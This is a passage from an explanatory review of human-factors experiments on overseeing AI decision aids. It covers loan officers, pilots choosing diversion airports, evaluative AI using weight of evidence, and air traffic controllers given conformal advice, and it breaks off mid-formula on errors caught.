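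Cau and Spano had predicted that feature-based explanations would lead to the most accurate decisions, but they did not find this. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they had decided in advance to count an accuracy result as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.01. Feature-based explanations had a *p*-value of 0.035 and counterfactual ones 0.015, so neither was significant.

An unplanned follow-up analysis, which separated cases by whether the AI was right, gave more encouraging results for counterfactual explanations. They had a positive coefficient for accuracy (0.87) but a negative interaction with correct AI answers (−0.84). If wrong AI answers were the baseline, as the wording suggests, the two figures nearly cancel out when the AI is right. The benefit would then have come almost entirely from people rejecting wrong recommendations, which is what an overseer needs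 to do. Because this result emerged from a search through several comparisons, it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment, preferably with more than three wrong recommendations.

People found the counterfactual explanations significantly harder to understand than the feature-based ones. As with the meal photographs, the explanations people rated lower may have been more useful, possibly because an altered application gives the officer something to test. If the AI would have approved the same loan for an applicant who differed only trivially, the officer may doubt that its refusal was sound.

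The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. When confidence was high, the odds that people agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high, and people found the decision easier. But in this set of loans, the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano conclude that designers need to make sure the stated confidence reflects how likely the AI is to be right.

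### Does the format fit, or is it just simple?

If cognitive fit theory is right, the best format should change with the task. An experiment with only one task can't show whether a format that works well there would lose its advantage on other tasks.

| Experiment | What it measured | Could people catch AI errors? | Support for cognitive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawshan and colleagues | Comprehension | Not tested | Some: the better format changed with the data |
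| Collaris and colleagues | Comprehension and confidence | Not tested | Little: a simpler chart did about as well |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Decision accuracy | Faulty AI misled them | Suggestive: the AI's output matched the question |
| Chanda and colleagues | Confidence and decision accuracy | Not the main comparison | None: confidence rose without accuracy |
| Robbemond and colleagues | Decision accuracy and confidence | Not tested: the AI was always right | Unclear: one task, and the content differed |
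| Herm | Decision accuracy and effort | Not tested | Unclear: one task |
| Cau and Spano | Decision accuracy and reliance | Possibly, with counterfactuals | Unclear: one task |

The comparison of rules and weights comes closest to what the theory predicts, because neither format was best throughout. But it mainly varied the data, while Vessey's theory is about the question people have to answer. CoXAM could help here because it counts the items someone must read, remember and calculate for a given question and format. A designer could use it to predict how well a format fits a question, instead of labelling a task "spatial" or "symbolic" after seeing the results.

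The chart experiments are the clearest case of a simpler display doing as well as a more elaborate one. They also count against a straightforward version of cognitive fit, since the waterfall plot matched the questions about adding up but gave no reliable advantage. However, removing detail does not always make an explanation easier to use. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant benefit from using a shallower tree or three weights instead of six.

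Haag also used cognitive fit theory to frame the meta-analysis described earlier, but averaging across tasks can hide opposite effects in different tasks. To find them, an experiment would have to test at least two formats on at least two oversight tasks, include enough wrong AI outputs, and count how many of those errors people caught with each combination of format and task. None of the experiments in the table did all of this.

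## Should the AI recommend a decision or support the steps towards it?

Most of the explanations described so far accompany a finished answer. An AI can instead help with the earlier steps of a decision, such as gathering facts, flagging problems or comparing options, and leave the answer to the overseer. The two designs give the overseer different work and cause different mistakes when the AI is wrong.

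### Reviewing someone else's answer

A loan officer working without an AI only has to decide whether to approve the loan. If an AI recommends refusing it, she also has to review that recommendation. In his dissertation, Zhang argues that this extra task pushes people into backward reasoning, in which they start from the AI's answer and look for reasons to accept or reject it. In forward reasoning, the officer would work from the facts of the case towards her own decision.

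Backward reasoning makes it easy to overlook whatever the AI left out. Suppose the applicant's employer has just announced that it is closing, but the AI has no data on employers. The AI recommends approval and shows a chart of the applicant's income, debts and payment history. Everything on the chart is correct, so an officer who checks it item by item will find no reason to object. The officer will think of the employer only if she considers the case for herself.

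Reviewing can also take as much effort as deciding, because the officer has to reconstruct reasoning she didn't do. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments were an exception.

The pilots Zhang interviewed said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected questioning every recommendation, because that would add to their work when they were busiest. If the AI's main output is a recommendation, they have to do one or the other.

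### The flight-diversion experiment

Pilots divert when they can't land at the planned airport, for example because of a technical failure or a sick passenger. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues had eight professional pilots discuss two mock-ups of an AI tool for choosing another airport. One recommended up to three airports. The other gave only hints about possible problems at each airport, but gave them throughout the flight. The discussions showed that pilots start working on a diversion long before they need one, by keeping track of conditions around them and always having a plan B. A recommendation that appears only in an emergency doesn't help them with this preparation.

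In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) then compared the two approaches in a flight simulator. They gave each of 32 professional pilots, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours, one of four versions of the tool, with eight pilots per version.

| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A table of nearby airports with runway, weather, fuel and flight time |
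| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, with up to three recommended airports and weak points in yellow or red |
| Continuous hints | The table, with possible problems in yellow or red | The same, with the colours adjusted to the emergency |
| Hints and recommendations | As with continuous hints | As with recommendations |

The AI scored each airport by adding up weighted points for criteria such as remaining fuel. The researchers told the pilots that the AI used nothing outside the table.

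Every pilot faced the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the AI sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. All but two pilots chose it. In the second, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The AI recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI, because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal. The researchers had expected resistance, because four pilots they consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe.

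The third scenario tested overreliance. Hamburg airport closed because of a power cut about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. The AI recommended Hanover, which is Hamburg's usual alternative and has good ground connections. But every other flight bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and the AI had no traffic data to show that Hanover was filling up.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
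|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Pilots given only recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots with no AI (*p* = 0.02, one-sided). The smaller increases with the other two versions were not statistically significant.

These results don't establish that hints are safer than recommendations. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with no AI. Applying their test to the six pilots who chose Hanover with recommendations and the four who did so with hints gives a *p*-value of about 0.30, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

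The last column of the table better measures who noticed the AI's blind spot, since two of the pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as the shorter distance. By this measure, pilots with both hints and recommendations did as well as pilots with no AI, and pilots with recommendations alone did worst. The two pilots with recommendations alone who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and considered the options for themselves, as one would expect if backward reasoning was the problem.

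Hints misled pilots too. A hint that makes one option look bad is a partial recommendation of the others. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who saw the same information without colour dismissed it as harmless or didn't mention it. Many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runways safe.

### Why the recommendations saved no time

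A recommendation should at least be quick, since the AI has already done the work. In the engine-failure scenario, all three AI versions did save time compared with no AI:

| Version | Average time saved | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 0.066 |
| Continuous hints | 99 seconds | 0.025 |
| Hints and recommendations | 119 seconds | 0.006 |

Pilots did not decide significantly faster with recommendations than with hints. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though this difference (*p* = 0.073) would miss the usual 5% threshold. No other pair of AI versions differed significantly in that scenario. When Hamburg closed, pilots were in no hurry, and the version made no difference to how fast they decided.

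The pilots' comments while deciding suggest an explanation. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone tended to start with the top airport and then look for reasons against it, which used up the time the recommendation had saved. Five of the eight pilots with hints used a plan they had prepared during normal flight. Six of the pilots with both treated the recommendation as confirmation of what they already had in mind, so they had less to check.

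Some of this saving came from pilots doing the work earlier. The researchers started timing when a pilot called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so they didn't count the time that pilots with hints had already spent studying airports. Moving this work earlier still helps pilots, because they have much more time in normal flight than in an emergency. A loan officer first sees each application when she opens it, so she would have no earlier chance to prepare.

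The pilots' preparation could also stop being useful. While they spent several minutes handling the failed engine, the aircraft moved on and their information about nearby airports went out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they then needed a convenient airport near their destination.

### Showing the situation or giving an order

Aviation researchers studied a similar choice well before modern AI. They distinguish a status display, which shows the state of the aircraft or its surroundings, from a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested both with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, and those with command displays did worst.

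Layton, Smith and McCoy found something similar in 1994 with 30 airline pilots and a flight-planning tool. Some versions of the tool left more of the planning to the pilot, and others proposed a complete route. Pilots who received a complete route were more likely to accept a poor one.

This is probably because a pilot can check a wrong fact against other facts. If a status display shows ice on the wings but the aircraft handles normally, she may become suspicious. A wrong command is harder to check because she first has to work out which ice condition it was based on. Status displays still caused harm in the icing experiment, and the red marks seem to have done so in the diversion experiment. Removing the final instruction therefore reduces the damage from bad information but does not eliminate it.

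### Process-oriented support

Zhang and colleagues developed a more general approach from the diversion experiment, called process-oriented support. The AI helps with the steps that lead to a decision, and makes a recommendation late or not at all. Designers first find out which step people struggle with. For the pilots, that step was gathering information. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said the tool's greatest value was a quick overview of facts they normally collect from several places, which even the version without AI gave them.

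The hard step is different in other jobs. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool for pathologists, who have to find small tumours in very large images. The tool guides them to suspicious regions without showing whether it classes them as cancer. Its designers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged regions can be fairly confident that the rest of the image is clear. Doctors diagnosing sepsis already had a tool that gave a risk score, and researchers proposed redesigning it to suggest which laboratory tests would best reduce the uncertainty. Both designs still require trust in the tool. For example, a pathologist who looks only at flagged regions will miss any tumour that the tool has failed to flag.

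Explanations serve a different purpose under this approach. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the AI's figures covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach to the runway. They needed to know whether a figure was the one they were looking for, and a chart of feature weights would not have shown this. Only three pilots wondered why the AI had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted its criteria.

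Process-oriented support also gives people control over how the AI works. Pilots who received recommendations could edit the criteria, and some relaxed them to see whether their preferred airport would then be ranked first. Those who succeeded took the result as confirmation, but it was weak evidence because they had adjusted the criteria until they got the ranking they wanted. The one pilot who could not get his preferred airport ranked first learned more, because the failure made him reconsider.

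Pilots disagreed about whether the tool should recommend anything. Seventeen found recommendations useful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the hints. One captain compared the problem to working with a first officer, who tends to agree if the captain names an airport first, so a careful captain lets the first officer speak first. Several pilots suggested that the AI should do the same.

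### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a related approach called evaluative AI. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right answer and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Of more than 100 people at one of Miller's talks, only three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, because people often prefer help that serves them worse, as they did in the experiment with meal photographs.

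Miller's main argument, which builds on data-frame theory, is that a recommendation gives the overseer a ready-made frame and the usual explanation only supports it. A counterfactual explanation may show why the AI did not choose another answer, but not why that answer might be right. Giving her evidence for and against every option should make her less likely to fixate on one frame. Miller also argues that this approach suits experts, who use intuition to find a few likely options and then test them. This is close to the recognition-primed decision model, although experts in that model often stop after one option.

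One way to produce such evidence is a quantity called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

weight of evidence = ln(probability of *x* if *h* is true ÷ probability of *x* if *h* is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 40% of borrowers who default have a recent late instalment, compared with 10% of those who repay. A late instalment has a weight of ln(0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.39 in favour of default. If 50% of borrowers who default and 80% of those who repay have a steady income, a steady income has a weight of ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) = −0.47. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.92 in favour of default.

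Even with this evidence, the applicant probably won't default if only 10% of all borrowers do. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the evidence multiplies them by 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, so her chance of defaulting is about 22%. An officer who sees a long bar for default and a short one against it could easily conclude that she is likely to default, unless the screen also shows how rare default is.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies this method to images of skin lesions. A clinician can pick a possible diagnosis and see which visual features support it and which count against it.

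### A favourable test

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested weight of evidence with 302 lay people. Each person rated the prices of 12 houses as low, medium or high, based on six features such as age and location. The researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which answer it was for. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no answer.

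| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability people gave an answer and whether it was right, so it rewards confidence only in correct answers. People scored best when they saw evidence on all three prices, and they took no longer. Just hiding the answer worked badly because people couldn't tell what the evidence supported and often ignored it.

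The overreliance figures need some care because, for the groups that saw no answer, Le and colleagues counted every match with the AI's wrong answer as overreliance, including cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone.

As before, the benefit depends on *p*, the share of cases in which the AI is right. Replacing the recommendation with evidence on every option changes the appropriate reliance rate by

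(1 − *p*) × 20.6 − *p* × 6.6 percentage points

The two numbers are the fall in overreliance and the rise in underreliance. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, which makes the change a gain of 7 points. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the change would be a loss of almost 4 points. The break-even accuracy is about 76%, assuming that people's rates of overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, which they might not if the AI was visibly better.

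In a separate study, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on every price used it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price when the true price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, so showing evidence on every price can't protect people when the evidence itself is misleading.

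### A test that found no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, obtained a much less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. A perfect set of estimates earned a bonus of £6. The groups received different help:

| Help | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
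|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, always shown | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The last group came closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that a person would get by always answering 50%. The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evidence on request did harm. But all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people who saw only a recommendation.

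Many people also used the evidence superficially. Of the 91 who could request it, 57 did so for every individual, and they usually opened both sides within seconds of each other. When describing how they decided, people without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 facts, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people handed some of their thinking over to the AI, which Miller's design should prevent.

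Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Kornowicz's question had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. People therefore saw something much like an ordinary feature-based explanation without the verdict. With three house prices, the comparison could reveal a close rival that a single explanation would have hidden. Kornowicz also drew the individuals from a pool of 20 cases, and the AI was right in 15 of them. At that accuracy, the rates from the house-price experiment would imply almost no difference between showing evidence and giving a recommendation.

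Neither experiment tested the people Miller had in mind. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. The participants were lay people guessing house prices or incomes for a small bonus, so they had much less reason to examine the evidence.

### Seeing the situation before the verdict

A simpler way to encourage forward reasoning is to show people the circumstances of a decision before the AI's verdict. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked lay people to decide whether a probe should land on Mars. Everyone saw six charts describing the proposed flight path, gave an initial answer, learned the AI's verdict and made a final decision. Some first saw three screens about satellite positions, dust storms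 and the angle of entry, and judged whether conditions were safe.

The researchers ran two studies with 90 people each. In the first, the AI was always right. People who saw the conditions reached the same verdict as the AI more often before they knew what it was, so the extra information had improved their own judgement. In the second, the AI was right 60% of the time. Seeing the conditions significantly reduced how often people ended up agreeing with it when it was wrong, but they still agreed in roughly 40% of those cases. They also reported more mental effort.

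The study's design gave these people a considerable advantage. The AI made mistakes only in particular weather conditions, and one of the screens showed the weather. The AI also told people whether it agreed with their assessment of the conditions, and this feedback was always correct. The study therefore shows that context helps when it includes what causes the AI to fail. Traffic at Hanover would have been such context, but a designer who knew that traffic mattered could also have given the AI traffic data.

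Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, used the same task to compare context with explanations. Their 180 participants saw the conditions, a one-sentence explanation of the AI's verdict, both, or neither. People who saw neither made the right final decision about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% in each of the other groups. There was no significant difference among those three groups. People who saw only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's answer. Two of the four groups came from the earlier studies, so the researchers did not randomly assign all participants in a single experiment.

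In both papers, every group answered before learning the AI's verdict, so the experiments varied what people knew but not when the advice arrived. Le and colleagues summarise earlier work on timing, which found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice, but radiologists who did so also made less use of good advice.

### When a recommendation is the better choice

The case for a recommendation is strongest when the AI is right much more often than the overseer and its mistakes do little harm. The break-even accuracy of 76% from the house-price experiment applies when accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a right one. If it is five times as harmful, the break-even accuracy rises to about 94%. These numbers come from one task and one group of lay people, but they show why the same AI might reasonably recommend films and only present evidence about tumours.

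The number of cases also matters, because an officer with hundreds of routine welfare claims can't weigh the evidence on both sides of each one. If she tries, she will probably skim it, as Kornowicz's participants did. Recommendations also suit decisions that people find easy because, as Zhang argues, an overseer who already has a view can use the AI as a second opinion.

Urgent decisions are less straightforward. The pilots with the heart-attack patient decided fastest when a recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made, but a recommendation on its own gave no such advantage. It may still help by raising an option that a person under pressure would overlook, such as a good airport where she has never landed. Four of the pilots said an AI could correct human errors this way. The diversion experiment could not test this benefit properly, because in its one difficult case the AI lacked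 the overlooked fact.

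## Should the AI reason the way its overseer does?

An overseer may reject a good recommendation just because it isn't what she would have done, so some researchers have tried to make an AI's advice resemble the overseer's own thinking. Much of this work comes from air traffic control, where controllers have sometimes rejected decision aids or used them in ways the designers didn't intend.

### Matching the answer or the reasoning

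Strategic conformance is the degree to which an AI's solution and method match those the individual overseer would choose. In *Strategic Conformance* (2017), a dissertation on air traffic control, Westin calls the solution the product and the reasoning behind it the process. An AI can match the overseer on one without matching on the other.

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are on paths that cross at a right angle. A controller can send either aircraft behind the other, or turn both slightly. Many controllers prefer to send one behind the other because it needs less watching, while others turn both so that the aircraft share the detour. An AI designed to save fuel might also send one behind the other. A controller who wanted less to watch would see the solution she prefers, although the AI chose it for a different reason. On another day, the most fuel-efficient route might need constant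 watching, and the AI's advice would surprise her.

An overseer can't observe the AI's reasoning directly. Westin notes that people infer it from the solutions they see, as they do with colleagues, so an overseer who keeps seeing familiar answers is likely to assume the reasoning is familiar too. Westin expects conformance to help most when a tool is new, because people can't learn to trust a tool they refuse to use.

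### Replaying controllers' own solutions

No available AI could reliably imitate an individual controller, so researchers in the European project MUFASA faked such an AI. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) is an early report of the experiment, and Westin's dissertation describes it in full.

Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland resolved conflicts in a simulator by hand, changing the aircraft's headings and speeds. About two weeks later they met the same conflicts again, with what they believed was automated advice. The advice was the controller's own earlier solution in half the cases and a colleague's different but safe solution in the rest. The researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work. They had 15 seconds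 to accept or reject each piece of advice.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement (standard deviations from the average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. The amount of traffic mattered about as much as the source of the solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully.

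Familiarity alone may not explain the gap between the two kinds of advice. Westin acknowledges that the simulated conflicts favoured certain solutions, for example because turning the aircraft one way meant a shorter detour. If most controllers chose the better solution, a colleague's contrasting solution would often have been worse, and they could have rejected it for that reason.

### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

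The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice that were based on their own solutions (25%). Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, examined three possible reasons with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers may not solve the same conflict the same way each time, may be biased against advice from a machine, or may not see from the display why the advice makes sense.

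To test consistency, the researchers gave all 14 controllers the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other traffic. Only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. The controllers were more consistent in whether they sent the aircraft they steered first behind or in front of the other one. Seven consistently sent it behind, four consistently sent it in front, and three did each twice.

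Asking the controllers for their preferences would not have shown what they actually do. Seven of them consistently produced a solution in which aircraft A passed behind aircraft B, but in the questionnaire nobody said they would do that, and four said they would send B behind A. A designer who wants to imitate an expert has to decide whether to copy what she does or what she says she does, and at what level of detail.

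Inconsistency could therefore explain many of the rejections in the first experiment, since a controller might not have chosen the same solution that day as she had two weeks earlier. Some of the "own" solutions also showed a typical pattern from several attempts rather than an exact replay.

The other two explanations got less support, though the groups were very small:

- **Source**: five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers described as coming from a controller or from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so neither the source nor conformance could make much difference. They still rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were identical.
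- **Display**: the nine trainees used two versions of a diagram showing which headings and speeds were safe. They found one version much better for understanding the advice, but it didn't change how much advice they accepted.

The trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own solutions and 12 of 18 that did not. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a separate report on the trainees, confirms that the effect of conformance was not significant. The difference of two acceptances is in the same direction as the first experiment's result but supports it only weakly.

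### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, tested advice from machine learning. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report simulations with 34 controllers, of whom 32 provided usable data (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI that handled routine traffic and gave three kinds of advice about conflicts:

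- **Personal advice** followed the individual controller's usual solution to that conflict.
- **Group advice** came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions.
- **Optimised advice** came from a model that ignored their preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with as small a detour as possible.

The researchers combined each kind of advice with three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also added a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts. They could accept or change the advice, and the Swedish controllers could also reject it.

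| | Conflict A (paths crossing at 68°) | Conflict B (paths crossing at 134°) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Controllers agreed most with optimised advice | No kind of advice was best overall |
| Sweden | Controllers agreed more with personal and optimised advice than with group advice | Controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice |

Controllers' changes to the planned distance between the aircraft followed a similar pattern. In the Italian conflict A, they changed it by an average of 0.54 nautical miles with optimised advice, 1.62 with personal advice and 1.52 with group advice. In the Swedish conflict A, the average change was instead largest with optimised advice, at 2.02, compared with 0.70 with personal advice and 1.45 with group advice, but no two of these averages differed significantly.

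The Italian result for conflict A is weak evidence against personalisation, because the personal advice had evidently not captured what the controllers wanted. They rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solutions than the personal advice was. The researchers had too little data to model one person with machine learning, so they worked out each controller's pattern from only six attempts, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much.

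The "optimised" advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came early and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came later than most personal advice and aimed for more than 10 nautical miles. A difference between the Italian and Swedish results may therefore be due more to the two models than to the controllers.

This distance mattered to the controllers. Westin and colleagues split each country's controllers into halves by how close their usual separation distance was to the optimised advice's target. In the Italian conflict B, with the written explanation on screen, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the planned distance, while the typical controller in the farther half changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. In the Swedish conflict B, the corresponding changes were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles.

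The pattern didn't hold in the Italian conflict A with the least information on screen, where the farther half agreed more with the optimised advice. The researchers reported 11 significant differences between the halves, but about four of the 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, two conflicts in each of two countries, and three levels of transparency) would look significant by chance. Preferred distance is a good candidate for a setting that controllers could adjust, but a new experiment should test it directly.

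Greater transparency had no significant overall effect, and the researchers saw signs that it made responses less favourable. They suggest that a controller who can read the planned distance can more easily see that it differs from the one she would choose. That could be a success for oversight. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project, points out that transparency should make people less likely to accept advice from a system that works badly.

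CORDIS also warns that personalised advice can push people towards a particular solution. All the simulated advice turned only one of the two aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both. Once the AI has selected an aircraft and drawn a new heading, the controller has that suggestion as a reference point, so her response may reveal less about her own way of working.

### Explanations in the overseer's own terms

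An AI can also keep its own answer but give the kind of reasons the overseer would use. *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations* (Giboney, Brown and colleagues, 2015) examines how the fit between a system's explanation and the user's own reasons affects acceptance. This differs from Vessey's idea of fit, which is between the display and the task.

Their setting was lie detection, for instance at border control, where people are right only about half the time. There is good reason to believe a system that does better, and resisting its advice leads to more mistakes. But an officer who does no better than chance probably has poor reasons for thinking that someone is lying. She may associate lying with nervousness, for example, and find an explanation persuasive because it mentions nervousness. The time she spends on the explanation would not show whether she was checking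 it. She might read a familiar reason quickly because it needs little thought, or dwell on it because it interests her, and accept the advice either way.

Dermatologists have much better reasons, so melanoma is a fairer test. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the system whose explanations, as mentioned earlier, raised confidence without significantly raising accuracy. Fourteen dermatologists marked 3,611 images with the features that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The AI learned to find these features, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that pointed to cancer. It then named and outlined them on the image. The explanation therefore described the steps that actually led to the diagnosis, and dermatologists could check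 them using their usual criteria.

The researchers compared the features the AI found with those that clinicians chose, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The average overlap was 0.27, about the same as the 0.28 between pairs of clinicians. By this measure, the AI reasoned about as much like a dermatologist as another dermatologist would, though the overlap was low in both cases.

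In the main study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. When they and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, they trusted the AI somewhat more if its reasons overlapped with theirs (a correlation of 0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The AI often explained that a mole was a "melanoma simulator", a label many clinicians didn't agree with. The researchers suspect that this is why the pattern didn't hold for moles.

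The explanations also made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often, on 79.5% of images compared with 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase was not statistically significant, and the plausible range was from a decrease of about one percentage point to an increase of about 11. The study therefore can't rule out a substantial increase in overreliance.

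A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), obtained better results. It tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when they also had its explanation (*p* = 0.013). The system was more accurate than the earlier one and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, so the dermatologists had less to read and what they read was more likely to be right.

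However, the dermatologists always saw the explanations on images they had already diagnosed without them, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. Some may also have come from following a good AI more often. In the cases with eye-tracking data, they agreed with the AI 87.4% of the time with explanations and 85.5% without.

Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists worked harder on an image when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their gaze paused an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed and 19.6 times when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement came with about five or six extra pauses in both conditions, so the dermatologists didn't need explanations that resembled their own reasoning to look harder at a disputed image. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between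 the two conditions.

### Accepted advice and safe advice

The controller experiments mainly measured whether people accept advice, not whether they reject bad advice. In MUFASA, every piece of advice would have kept the aircraft apart, and the researchers told the controllers so. If every workable solution counts as a right output, underreliance fell from 43.4% to 25.0% when the advice matched the controller's own solution. The experiment couldn't measure overreliance because none of the advice was wrong.

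Acceptance may sometimes be a poor guide. In the 2015 follow-up, where experienced controllers accepted almost everything, two participants reported accepting advice they disagreed with, although agreement ratings were high overall. Westin also warns that conformance can influence trust regardless of how well the system performs.

This warning applies to a plan that Westin and colleagues proposed in the follow-up. A new system would first give controllers the solutions they would have chosen, then gradually introduce better ones as trust grew. Controllers might benefit from solutions they would once have rejected. But they would have learned to trust the system because it agreed with them, and that agreement is little evidence that the solutions that differ from theirs are sound.

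A more basic objection is that advice that resembles the overseer's thinking may share her mistakes. Suppose a loan officer is too suspicious of self-employed applicants, and the bank trains an AI on her past decisions. The AI will recommend refusing many of them and give the reasons she would have given. She will find the advice sensible, and each agreement may make her more confident in a wrong judgement. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues cite an experiment on tasks such as guessing ages from photographs, in which people saw a machine with human-like errors as more accurate, useful and predictable.

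Imitation can also make the AI less able to detect what people miss. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues accept this loss in their melanoma system because they think dermatologists gain more from explanations they can verify. Their choice makes sense if the AI's errors are mostly ones that a dermatologist can spot, such as an outline around a feature that isn't there. It is less convincing for a melanoma that lacks the usual features, which both the AI and the dermatologist may mistake for a mole.

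The best reply is that an overseer more easily notices a departure from reasoning she knows. Westin lists this as an argument for imitating controllers, and also lists the opposing argument that the automation will repeat their mistakes. If the loan officer always starts with debt payments as a share of income, and the AI does too, she will quickly notice if it uses the wrong income. If it reached its answer through hundreds of weak statistical patterns, she might not know where to look for the error.

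Both arguments can be true, because they concern different errors. A simple formula puts them together:

errors caught = AI errors × (1 − *s*) × *d*

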